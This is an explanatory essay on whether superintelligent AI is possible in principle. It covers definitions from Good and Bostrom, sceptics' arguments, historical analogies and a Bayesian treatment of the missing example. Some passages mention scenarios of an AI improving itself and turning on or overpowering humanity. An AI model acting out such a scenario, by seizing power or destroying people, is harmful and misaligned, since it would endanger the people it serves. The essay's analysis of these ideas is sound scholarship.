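# Is superintelligent AI possible in principle, and what would prove it?

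## What does it mean to say that superintelligence is possible?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of intelligence that would greatly outdo people in virtually every kind of thinking they care about, from mathematics and engineering to strategy and writing books. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1960s, mostly in connection with artificial intelligence (AI). They still disagree about whether it could exist, partly because they use the words differently. Some use "superintelligence" to mean a machine cleverer than any one person, and others to mean a machine cleverer than all of humanity. "Possible" can mean anything from "free of contradiction" to "going to happen".

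### Good's definition and Bostrom's

The statistician I. J. Good gave the first well-known definition of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design still better ones, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. One can accept the definition and doubt his prediction of an explosion, although the two usually appear together. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, quotes both in a single passage at the start of his analysis in *The Singularity*.

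The definition in common use today comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom rightly says in an endnote that this is very similar to Good's definition, but there are important differences. Bostrom's "intellect" doesn't have to be a machine, as Good's did, and could also be an enhanced brain or a network of people. "Virtually all" also allows for a few weak spots, whereas Good required superiority in all intellectual activities. Bostrom leaves open whether a superintelligence would have conscious experience. He calls his definition tentative, and it is loose, since he gives no figure for "greatly" and doesn't list the domains of interest.

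The largest difficulty is the word "humans". Good compares the machine with individuals, "any man however clever". Read strictly, his definition requires more than any person has achieved, because the machine must beat the best chess player at chess, the best lawyer at law and the best chemist at chemistry. It need not, however, beat all of these people working together. Bostrom's short definition does not specify whether he means individuals or groups. A chapter later, he first writes of outperforming "the best current human minds", which is close to Good's standard. Two pages on, he defines a superintelligence made up of many smaller minds and requires it to outstrip "any current cognitive system", a term he is willing to apply to firms, countries and even humankind as a whole.

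These two thresholds are far apart. Building a space shuttle, one of Bostrom's examples of divided labour, takes many engineers working on many components. A machine might be a better aerospace engineer than anyone alive and still be unable to do what the whole organisation does. Other authors choose one threshold or the other. Shanahan (2012) reports that Chalmers uses the label AI+ for a system "more intelligent than the most intelligent human", which is the individual standard. A contributor to the online discussion *Why are we giving up on plain "superintelligence" so quickly* proposes separating "smarter and more capable than any human" from "smarter and more capable than humanity as a whole". This distinction is useful because evidence that a machine could pass the individual threshold may fall well short of showing that it could pass the collective one.

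Superintelligence, on Bostrom's definition, requires breadth as well as a high level of performance. Bats interpret sonar better than people do and calculators are better at arithmetic, but neither is a superintelligence. Bostrom also gives the chess program Deep Fritz as an example of a system that doesn't qualify. A specialised system like Deep Fritz handles one task or a narrow family of tasks, while a general-purpose system is meant to handle most intellectual tasks. The leading example of a general-purpose system at present is a large language model equipped with tools such as a web browser and a place to run code. "General-purpose" describes the range of tasks a system attempts, not how well it does them, so a general-purpose system can still be mediocre.

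Chess programs can beat every human player, but they can do nothing except play chess. It was once reasonable to think that the highest level of skill at such a task would require general intelligence. Bostrom quotes Douglas Hofstadter's speculation in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might well get bored with chess and ask to discuss poetry.

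### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three ways an intellect could exceed the human one. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for a reading group on his book, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but faster by roughly several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain detailed enough to do that brain's intellectual work, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times biological speed, he estimates, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. In four hours it could do 40,000 hours of thinking, equivalent to about four and a half years without sleep. The emulation need not be cleverer than the person it copies,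 who could reach all the same conclusions with enough time.

A collective superintelligence gains its advantage by combining many smaller intellects. Bostrom imagines a planet, MegaEarth, with our present means of communication but a million times our population. If one person in every ten billion is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once, and he expects that new ideas would appear there very quickly.

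One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* objected that scientific discoveries have not increased in proportion to the number of scientists. By the commenter's own unpublished count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, which the commenter blamed on poor organisation. Others in the thread thought it more likely that earlier scientists had taken the easiest discoveries. Nobody there had data that could decide between the two explanations. Either way, a million times as many researchers might not make a million times as many discoveries. Bostrom defines collective superintelligence by performance, not headcount, so MegaEarth would qualify only if its inhabitants could work together effectively.

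Quality superintelligence is the hardest form to picture. Bostrom defines it as a system at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". He concedes that nobody has experience of intelligence above the human range, so he compares humans with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours. Chimpanzees do not acquire complex language even when people train them intensively, and ants do not acquire it by living in large, well-ordered societies. Some of the difference between people and other animals therefore comes from the architecture of the human brain, rather than from speed or numbers. A quality superintelligence would have a further faculty that added as much to human thought as language would add to an ape's. The idea assumes that one mind can be smarter than another overall, but critics dispute that intelligence forms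 a single scale.

Bostrom argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence could, given time, develop the technology to create the other two. This is plausible, but it assumes that the other two are possible. Even a very fast brain emulation could not build a physically impossible mind. Proof that fast brain emulation is feasible would therefore establish that speed superintelligence is possible, but leave open whether a higher quality of thinking is.

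### Four meanings of "possible"

People who say that superintelligence is possible may be making any of four claims.

The weakest claim is that the idea is coherent, meaning that a description of a superintelligence, unlike that of a largest prime number, contains no contradiction. A stronger claim is that physics permits superintelligence, so some arrangement of matter and energy would meet the definition. A still stronger claim is that humans could build it with the knowledge, materials and time they could realistically obtain. The strongest claim is that present methods will produce it, which usually means training ever larger neural networks with more data and computing power.

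Each of these claims entails all the weaker ones. If present methods will produce a superintelligence, then people can build one. If people can build one, it is physically possible, and anything physically possible is free of contradiction. Evidence for a weaker claim does not by itself support a stronger one, but disproving a weaker claim also disproves every stronger one. A contradiction in the idea of superintelligence would therefore disprove all four claims, while a flaw in present methods undermines only the claim about those methods.

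Logical coherence does not guarantee physical possibility, and computability theory supplies an example. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that there are far more mathematical functions than any step-by-step procedure could compute. A machine that computed one of the others can be described without contradiction, but Fox argues that it cannot exist. He relies on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a physical process can compute only what a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute. The thesis is not a theorem, and Fox bases it on what is known of quantum mechanics. If it holds, such a machine is physically impossible. Superintelligence as Bostrom defines it does not require one, because a machine could outdo people without computing uncomputable functions.

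Bostrom's book gives an example of the gap between physics and engineering. Evolution produced human intelligence, so simulating evolution on a computer might produce it again. Bostrom estimates the computing power needed to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. He puts the number of neurons alive in the world's animals at any one time at about 10^25, nearly all of them in insects and other small creatures. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 arithmetical operations per second. Multiplying 10^25 neurons by 1,000 operations per second and by a billionfold speed-up gives 10^37 operations per second. With cruder or more detailed models of the neuron, his estimates range from 10^31 to 10^44.

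The fastest supercomputer when Bostrom was writing, the Chinese Tianhe-2, performed about 3.4 × 10^16 floating-point operations per second. Reaching 10^37 would take some 300 billion billion such machines. A collection of that size would break no known law of physics, but nobody could build it. Bostrom estimates that computers had been getting ten times faster roughly every 6.7 years. Even a full century at that pace would bring the fastest machine only to the bottom of his range.

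Proving that physics permits the evolution computer would not tell engineers how to make one. If someone proved that engineers will never make one, physics might still permit it, and the prospects for superintelligence by other routes would be much the same. Bostrom notes that a search deliberately aimed at intelligence could avoid much of evolution's waste. This might reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude or by twenty-five, and he does not think anyone can say which.

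Arguments about superintelligence sometimes confuse whether it is possible with whether it will be built. Chalmers holds it unlikely that human processing is "even close to the limits of what is physically possible". This is a claim about physics, and it gives no reason to expect results from any particular laboratory. Conversely, the blunders of current AI systems may be good evidence about present methods, but they don't show that superintelligence is physically impossible. In a line reproduced by the online archive organism.earth, Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No one did, but the failure of his forecast doesn't make his 1965 definition any less coherent.

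### Existence proof, proof of concept and demonstration

People also support these claims with different kinds of evidence. One kind is an existence proof, an actual instance of a thing, natural or built, which shows that the thing can exist. Birds are the usual example. Bostrom writes that they showed heavier-than-air flight was physically possible and prompted people to attempt flying machines, although the first aeroplanes that worked did not flap their wings. An existence proof is conclusive about coherence and physical possibility, since anything that exists must be both coherent and physically possible. But it only proves that the level of ability seen in the instance is possible, so a sparrow does not prove that anything can fly faster than sound. A natural instance also leaves open whether people can make their own.

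A proof of concept is a small or partial working version whose behaviour supports inferences about the full version. It is only as strong as those inferences, which need their own defence. Bostrom describes an experiment in which rats were given an implant that read signals from a dozen or two electrodes in one part of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and passed a processed version to a neighbouring part. With the implant, the rats did better on a simple memory task than rats normally can. This shows that an implant can improve one kind of memory in one animal. Whether we can infer anything from this about large improvements in people depends on questions that Bostrom lists and the experiment did not answer, including whether the method works for more than a couple of memories and whether the implant made the rats worse at something else.

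A demonstration is a public, checked performance that a system below the claimed level could not plausibly have produced. A chess program that beats the world champion in an open match, under tournament rules and with the moves recorded, has demonstrated superhuman chess. If a company announces that its program beat the champion in private, outsiders cannot yet treat the win as a demonstration. A demonstration of superintelligence would have to cover a great many domains, and it is much harder to say what test would be sufficient.

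A successful demonstration of superintelligence would also be an existence proof, so it would settle whether superintelligence is possible. But something may be possible long before anyone can demonstrate it, and during that time people may have good reasons to believe it is possible or to doubt it.

Superintelligent AI is possible in principle if no law of logic, mathematics or physics forbids a machine that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Whether anyone knows how to build such a machine, and whether present methods lead to one, are separate questions that depend on different evidence.

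## Is superintelligence only speculation until someone builds one?

People on all sides of the debate agree that nobody has built a superintelligence. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused the company and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by pursuing superintelligence. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, a report on the row that followed, calls superintelligence hypothetical. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) regards it as a grave danger but concedes that it does not exist and that researchers therefore cannot test whether it is safe.

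Some critics argue that superintelligence is not a subject for science until someone can show a working example. Defenders reply that the human brain proves at least human-level intelligence is possible, and that people often reason soundly about things nobody has made yet.

### The sceptical argument and its holders

No single critic sets out the whole argument. Assembled from several of them, it has four premises and a conclusion:

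1. Nobody has ever built or observed a superintelligence.
2. Nobody has a prototype that could serve as a proof of concept.
3. Nobody knows how to build one, and no accepted theory shows that anyone could.
4. A claim about something with no instance, no prototype and no theory behind it is speculation, not science.
5. Superintelligence is therefore speculation until someone builds one.

The essayist Freddie deBoer argues for premises 3 and 4 in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*. He criticizes the idea of "runaway AI", a version of Good's intelligence explosion that ends in godlike intelligence. He calls this an "entirely unproven leap" and says no computer scientist has equations showing that it must happen. He also complains that nobody has stated what would count as the event, so no prediction about it can turn out wrong.

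The computer scientist Cal Newport is blunter in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written two days after Coxon's resignation. He says that we have no idea how to create superintelligent machines and adds, "We don't even know if they're possible." In an earlier essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he imagines a speaker who tells a bioethics conference how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would want to know why the speaker expects anyone to clone a dinosaur, and would laugh at an answer that amounted to "genetics is moving fast."

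In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Mohamed El Louadi (2025) reports "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good predicted one in a 1965 article. He writes that self-improvement experiments have produced modest gains over one or two rounds and then levelled off, and that human researchers conceived every major architectural advance from 2023 to 2025.

He also finds diminishing returns. Annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This last comparison is weak because MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains had to shrink as models approached that limit, whether or not the models were improving more slowly.

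A commenter in an online discussion of AI risk defended premise 2 by comparing nuclear weapons with an imaginary sorcerer-king. The commenter argued that we can roughly predict what a larger nuclear war would do from the bombs the United States dropped on Japan, because bigger bombs mostly make bigger craters of the same kind. The commenter then imagined a 3,300-year-old Hittite sorcerer-king who bursts out of his tomb and destroys Turkish armoured vehicles with lightning from his eyes. Biologists and physicists could not say what else he might do, because he is not a more powerful version of anything they know. He would be much less mysterious if laboratories had already grown younger sorcerer-kings whose gaze could barely heat a burrito.

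The commenter thinks superintelligence resembles the sorcerer-king. Engineers can analyse smaller and cheaper transistors, but the powers that people attribute to superintelligence are different in kind and often very vague. The comparison is more useful than a bare demand for proof because it implies that a feeble but working version would help. Someone in the same discussion replied that well-funded researchers are trying to build a superintelligence, while nobody is trying to raise sorcerer-kings. That is a reason to pay attention, but poor evidence that superintelligence is possible. European princes paid alchemists for centuries to make gold from base metals, and the alchemists never succeeded.

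### Two conclusions from the same premises

The strong version of the argument is that superintelligence is probably impossible because none has ever existed. The weak version is only that nobody can justify confident claims about what a superintelligence could do.

Most of the critics above hold something nearer the weak version. Newport says we do not know whether superintelligence is possible, not that it is impossible. El Louadi calls the intelligence explosion "an elegant theoretical possibility". The sorcerer-king comparison is about what we can predict, and it assumes that the sorcerer-king has already climbed out of his tomb, so it does not question whether he is possible. DeBoer comes closer to the strong version. His subtitle denies that runaway AI is a scientific concept, and his title says we have no reason to believe that it can happen, though that does not give us a reason to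 believe that it can't.

The strong version turns up more often in conversation than in essays. One reader of Newport's dinosaur essay wrote that nobody has observed a creation outperforming its creator, and compared the idea to cloning a Tyrannosaurus, which no number of people could do. Yampolskiy also lists "Superintelligence is Impossible" among the standard technical objections, although some people who raise it rely on mathematical arguments rather than the lack of an example.

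The critics also dispute more than whether superintelligence is possible. DeBoer's scenario needs an AI that becomes superintelligent by improving itself, acquires intentions and then wants to destroy humanity. A machine could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence without self-improvement, intentions or a wish to destroy humanity. Showing that the full scenario is far-fetched may therefore show nothing about whether such a machine could exist.

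In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and researcher Dejan Grba writes that Bostrom's superintelligence "remains a mere assumption", because nobody knows whether a computer can emulate human intelligence and Bostrom does not explain how a superintelligence would arise. The second complaint is unfair, because Bostrom describes several routes, including brain emulation and biological enhancement, as even El Louadi acknowledges. But describing a route does not show how to build a superintelligence, and Grba's first complaint stands until someone supplies an argument that computers can do what brains do.

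### The bomb, the aeroplane and perpetual motion

The strong version assumes that things nobody has made are probably impossible to make. The history of the nuclear bomb shows how badly this assumption can fail.

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. If an atom that absorbed one neutron gave off two, those two could set off two more atoms, and the reaction would multiply. He knew of no element that behaved this way. That month newspapers reported that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, which used far more energy than they released. Szilard patented his idea and tested one element after another without success. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, and suggested dropping it. Within days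 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had found evidence that neutrons split uranium.

By March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, had written a memorandum on how to make an atomic bomb. They calculated that about a pound of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and that a five-kilogram bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite. Nobody had yet seen a nuclear chain reaction or isolated more than a trace of uranium-235. It would still have been a mistake to conclude from the lack of a working example that the bomb was probably impossible.

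The memorandum estimated that a bare sphere of uranium-235 needs half a kilogram to sustain the reaction, but it needs roughly 50 kilograms. Its main conclusion still held because it rested on measurements of how uranium behaves and on a theory that connected those measurements to an explosion.

The first prototype came in December 1942, when Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor and ran it at half a watt. The reactor proved that a chain reaction could sustain itself, but it used slow neutrons in natural uranium, whereas a bomb needs fast neutrons in highly purified material. Physicists still needed theory to get from one to the other. In July 1945, at the Trinity test in New Mexico, a plutonium device exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. The uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later had a different design, which nobody had test-fired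 because its makers trusted their calculations and their experiments on its parts.

The bomb is a counterexample to the rule, but it also makes deBoer's complaint about missing equations more serious, because Frisch and Peierls had a calculation and nobody has a comparable one for superintelligence. The closest equivalents are the "scaling laws" that El Louadi discusses, formulas that relate a model's error at its training task to the data and computing power used to train it. Researchers can use them to predict how far the error will fall, but not at what level of error, if any, a system would outdo people in virtually every domain.

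Birds showed that powered flight was possible, but not that a machine could carry a person. In the early 1900s the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that size was the obstacle, because doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. His geometry was correct, and it made large flying machines harder to build, but not impossible with a light and powerful enough engine. On 8 December 1903 Samuel Langley's piloted aeroplane collapsed into the Potomac River at launch, its second failure in two months. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew theirs in North Carolina, and their longest flight that day lasted 59 seconds.

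Sceptics were right about perpetual motion. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for machines that run for ever without fuel. The academicians could not appeal to the conservation of energy, which physicists did not formulate until the 1840s. But the long record of failure was good evidence, because inventors had been trying for centuries with wheels, weights and water that any workshop could supply. Conservation of energy later gave a stronger reason to reject such machines, because it explains why every attempt failed and also rules out designs that nobody has tried.

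We cannot estimate from three cases how often unbuilt things turn out to be possible. A reader who replied to Newport's dinosaur essay cites "abundant historical evidence" that technologies which once seemed like science fiction get invented. Such technologies do get invented, but people remember the ones that worked. Another reader pointed out that fusion power always seems to be fifteen years away. Fusion is possible, because the Sun runs on it, so the delay is evidence of difficult engineering more than of a natural limit.

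### How much should the missing example count?

If people would probably have produced a thing by now were it possible, the lack of an example counts against its possibility. The more probable an example would have been, the more its absence counts. El Louadi is therefore right to reject, as a general rule, the familiar reply to sceptics that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence".

Suppose, purely for illustration, that superintelligence is possible in 50 of 100 worlds, and that each of those 50 had a 20% chance of having a demonstration by now. We would expect ten of them to have had one and 40 not to. The 50 worlds where superintelligence is impossible would have had none either. Our world has had no demonstration, so it is one of these 90. Superintelligence is possible in 40 of them, or 44%, down from 50% of the original 100.

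If the chance of seeing a demonstration were 90%, only five of the 50 worlds where superintelligence is possible would lack one, as would all 50 worlds where it is impossible. The probability that superintelligence is possible would then fall to 5 in 55, or 9%.

In general, if *p* is the probability of "possible" before we consider the missing example, and *d* is the chance that we would have seen one by now if it is possible, the updated probability is

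*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

The starting probability matters too:

| Chance of having seen one by now, if possible | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 8% | 44% | 88% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 1% | 9% | 47% |

The strong version needs a high value of *d*. For the perpetual-motion machine, *d* was high because the materials were cheap and many people tried to build one. It was close to zero for the atomic bomb in March 1940, because physicists had known about fission for little more than a year and nobody had enough uranium-235 to make a bomb.

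If superintelligence needs anything like the computing power of modern machines, most of the sixty years without success did not test whether it can be built. The fastest computer of the mid-1960s performed about three million arithmetic operations per second, roughly a ten-billionth of Tianhe-2's speed in 2013. El Louadi's own spending figures also suggest that much of the money has arrived since 2020. A low value of *d* is therefore reasonable so far, although each further year of heavy spending without success would raise it.

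The lack of an example is also stronger evidence about difficulty than about possibility. Suppose superintelligence is easy in 25 of the 50 worlds where it is possible, so that 90% of those 25 would have one by now, and so hard in the other 25 that none would. Removing the worlds that have one lowers the probability of "easy" from 25% to about 3%. It raises "hard but possible" from 25% to about 32%, and "impossible" from 50% to about 65%.

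El Louadi uses the same reasoning for a narrower purpose, to call for "a Bayesian update" (a revision of probabilities in light of evidence) towards scepticism about near-term catastrophe. Sixty years without an intelligence explosion are more direct evidence about what will happen soon than about what physics allows. He does not say how large the update should be, and nobody can without some value for *d*.

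### What the weak version establishes

The historical cases don't refute the weak version. Frisch and Peierls could estimate the power of a bomb that did not exist because they had measured quantities and a theory, but people who predict what a superintelligence would do usually have neither.

Even a prototype would not have made predictions reliable. In 1954, after nine years of nuclear tests, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, in the Pacific, to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, one of its ingredients, would add almost nothing to the explosion. Nuclear weapons do not always follow the simple rule that bigger bombs make bigger craters, which the commenter contrasted with the sorcerer-king.

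No superintelligence exists, so disputes about what one could do militarily can't be settled by observation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. They report fears that advanced AI could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's reply that even a superintelligence would find countermeasures hard to overcome.

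Researchers can narrow the dispute about superintelligence before anyone builds one. The way sound travels through seawater limits what any intellect can detect with a given set of sensors, and engineers can study that limit today. By definition, a superintelligence would be much better than people at designing submarines, unless that was one of its few weak spots. The definition doesn't settle whether it could defeat a particular navy, because that also depends on what the navy does and what equipment the machine controls.

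Some defenders argue from analogies because there is no prototype. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* grants that superintelligence has never existed, then matches thirteen ways it could go wrong with historical cases. One is the British colonisation of Australia, in which a society with stronger technology and organisation devastated the Aboriginal population. The case shows that an imbalance of power can be disastrous for the weaker side, but it gives no evidence that a machine could acquire that much power over people. A writer with different expectations could also choose a precedent that ended less badly.

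In *AI Going Rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). They found many bold claims with little support, and concluded that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. That is fair for scenarios, but a single superintelligent AI would prove that superintelligence is possible in principle, and a sound theorem or law of physics could disprove it.

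The weak version applies to sceptics too. Newport says that if superintelligence is possible, we are "many, many key technical innovations away" from it. To count the missing innovations, he would need at least a rough idea of the finished machine, and he has just said that we have no idea how to build one. In an essay published a day earlier, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he makes the better-supported claim that agents based on large language models cannot become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are uneven and limited. People can check that claim against what the agents do. He adds that such agents can cause great harm without being superintelligent, which people can also investigate now.

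### Who has to prove what?

*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks public figures' arguments about AI risk into numbered premises. It lists "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof" as one premise of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's argument. Another, which he leaves unstated, is that it is extraordinary to claim AI will destroy humanity.

In the calculation above, an extraordinary claim is one with a low starting probability, and it does need strong evidence. But "AI will destroy humanity" and "superintelligence is possible" have different starting probabilities. If the destroyer is a superintelligence, the first claim includes the second and adds several more conditions, so it cannot be more probable. Andreessen can therefore demand extraordinary proof that AI will destroy humanity and still accept ordinary evidence that superintelligence is possible.

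Someone who claims that superintelligence is possible in principle does not have to build it, but does have to give a reason. Failing to find a law against it is not enough, since there may be laws we do not know. Someone who claims that it is impossible has to identify the obstacle, just as conservation of energy is the obstacle to perpetual motion. One side's failure to prove its case does not prove the other side right. If both fail, we should conclude, as Newport does, that we do not know.

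DeBoer's point about falsifiability applies more to the claim that superintelligence is possible than to the claim that it is impossible. The philosopher Karl Popper noted that observation can verify a statement that something exists but can never refute it, because there is always somewhere else to look. "A superintelligence could exist" has the same logical form, as did "a nuclear bomb could exist" in 1940. One example would be enough to refute "No superintelligence can exist." The possibility claim can still be scientific, because people can test the theory behind it, as physicists tested the theory behind the bomb long before they had one. DeBoer is right, though, that a claim can't be tested if it is so vague that nobody could recognise whether it was true.

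People who say that a company will soon build a superintelligence have the most to prove. Newport's Tyrannosaurus comparison suits their claim, but it doesn't suit the question of whether superintelligence is possible. Tyrannosaurs once existed, so his conference audience would have no reason to doubt that they are possible. But no usable Tyrannosaurus DNA is known to have survived 66 million years, and the audience would be right to ask the speaker how anyone will get round that.

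Decisions about safety follow a different standard, because people often take precautions against things they cannot prove will happen. The reader who replied to Newport researches the safety of superintelligence but doubts that language models will lead to it. This reader pointed out that nobody can prove a space heater beside the curtains will start a fire, but sensible people move the heater. The example supports acting on a probability, but it doesn't show how probable harm from superintelligence is, whereas for space heaters we have records of actual fires.

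In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) report a practical objection from the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compares safety work on superintelligence to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. They answer that researchers have already published much work on AI safety, and that AI systems are already in use, so designers can make them more capable and safer at the same time. The number of publications proves little, since people could publish many airbag designs without knowing what a car was. Pointing to existing systems is a better answer to Littman, if those systems resemble a superintelligence closely enough for the lessons to carry over.

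## Does the human brain show that something smarter could be built?

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, and people have used theirs to prove theorems, design aeroplanes and write novels. The brain is therefore an existence proof that matter can think at the human level, and the main positive argument for superintelligence starts there:

1. The brain is a physical system, and it produces human-level intelligence.
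2. Human-level intelligence is therefore physically possible.
3. Nothing suggests that evolution stopped at the best possible arrangement of matter for thinking.
4. A more intelligent system is therefore probably possible too.
5. Some possible system is intelligent enough to be a superintelligence, and it could be a machine.

The first two steps are hard to reject unless one thinks minds are not physical. The later steps are inferences, and the brain is at most a proof of concept for anything above the human level. Step 5 is easy to overlook. A machine one per cent cleverer than the cleverest person would satisfy step 4 but would not greatly exceed people in virtually all domains.

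### Did evolution stop at a maximum?

Natural selection favours intelligence only as far as it helps animals leave descendants. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and adults have to find enough food to power their brains, which use about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. A mutation that made people cleverer would not have spread if, through hunger and dangerous births, it left them with fewer surviving children overall. These limits do not apply to a machine, which can fill a building and take its power from the grid.

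Evolution also proceeds by small changes, each of which has to work in a living animal. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski (2016), in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, compares intelligence with speed. A motorcycle is faster than a cheetah, though someone living before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could be. No series of small changes leads from an animal to a motorcycle, so evolution had to produce people first, who then built one. There may likewise be minds much smarter than ours that evolution on Earth could not reach directly.

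The comparison is fair but limited, because a motorcycle beats a cheetah only in speed. It cannot climb a rocky hillside or feed itself. Engineers have often outdone animals on a single measure, usually by using far more energy, but a superintelligence would have to outdo people on nearly every intellectual measure.

Fossils show that our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over the past three million years. *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a summary of a long paper on whether investments in thinking are worthwhile, takes this growth as evidence that each addition to the brain brought a larger gain in fitness than the last, presumably because the wiring was also improving. We would not expect increasing gains if brains had been close to a limit. But fitness is not the same as intelligence, and human brains have been about their present size for at least 100,000 years.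 Growth may have stopped because larger brains made birth harder and needed more food, or because extra brain became less useful, and nobody can tell which from skulls.

Bostrom suggests that humans are probably the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilisation. He thinks we fill that niche because we got there first, not because we are ideally suited to it. This is a guess from a single case, but it gives a reason not to expect human intelligence to be the maximum possible.

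### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers sets out the argument more carefully, in three premises. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person. The extension premise is that this AI will lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than any human. The amplification premise is that AI+ will lead to AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He adds rough time limits and makes exceptions for "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the machines. Those details matter to a forecast, but superintelligence is possible in principle if nothing in nature rules out any of the three stages.

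Chalmers gives two routes to the first stage, one of which is brain emulation. He argues that if the brain is a machine, and people can simulate it closely enough to roughly reproduce its behaviour, the simulation will be as intelligent as the brain. Some critics use Gödel's theorem to argue that no computer can match a human mind. Chalmers answers that an AI need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain depends on some unusual quantum process, engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same process. Others object that an emulation would lack real understanding or consciousness. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, as Bostrom's definition allows.

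The objection that Chalmers takes most seriously is that some non-physical part of the mind affects what the brain does and that nobody could reproduce it artificially. He sees little evidence for this but does not regard the matter as settled. Anyone who accepts the objection will reject the argument at step 1.

His other argument is based on evolution. An unguided process with no foresight produced human intelligence, so people, who do have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. One objection is that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. We could only be discussing the question on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence, so we can't infer from its success here how often it succeeds. That is a good reason to doubt that engineers could easily repeat the process, but it doesn't affect whether such intelligence is physically possible, because humans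 have it even if evolution was lucky.

The extension premise takes the argument past the human level. Chalmers supports it by describing extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't necessarily produce smarter children. Machine learning and artificial evolution probably are, because people can improve the algorithms or run them for longer.

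Brain emulation is the route to AI with the clearest support from biology, but it may not lead beyond human-level intelligence. Making an accurate emulation more accurate only brings it closer to the original person. Chalmers admits that going further would require another method. Researchers might alter the emulated brain, or learn enough from it to design something better. The existence of the brain therefore supports human-level AI more directly than it supports anything smarter.

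An opponent can also argue that human intelligence is at a limit, either an absolute one or a local peak, where every small change makes it worse. Chalmers finds an absolute limit unlikely, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to one. He responds to the local peak argument that minds can differ in an enormous number of ways, so there are many ways to improve, and that designers can go straight to a very different design without passing through the ones in between. These replies are reasonable, but they rest on general considerations, since nobody has mapped the possible designs for a mind.

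### What Cegłowski grants

Cegłowski thinks worrying about superintelligence distracts from real problems with AI, so his concessions are informative. He lists six premises that he says Bostrom's argument for a dangerous intelligence explosion needs. Most of his objections are to the last two.

| Premise | Cegłowski's view | Does possibility depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking minds exist | Accepts it | Yes |
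| The brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, piece of matter | Accepts it | Yes |
| Many kinds of mind are possible, some perhaps much smarter than ours | Sees no reason for a limit near the human level, but doubts that intelligence is a single quantity | Yes |
| Computers can still become much smaller and faster | Accepts that the physical limits are high | Only for speed |
| An AI would develop at the speed of electronics | Disputes it | No |
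| An AI would repeatedly redesign itself to become smarter | Disputes it | No |

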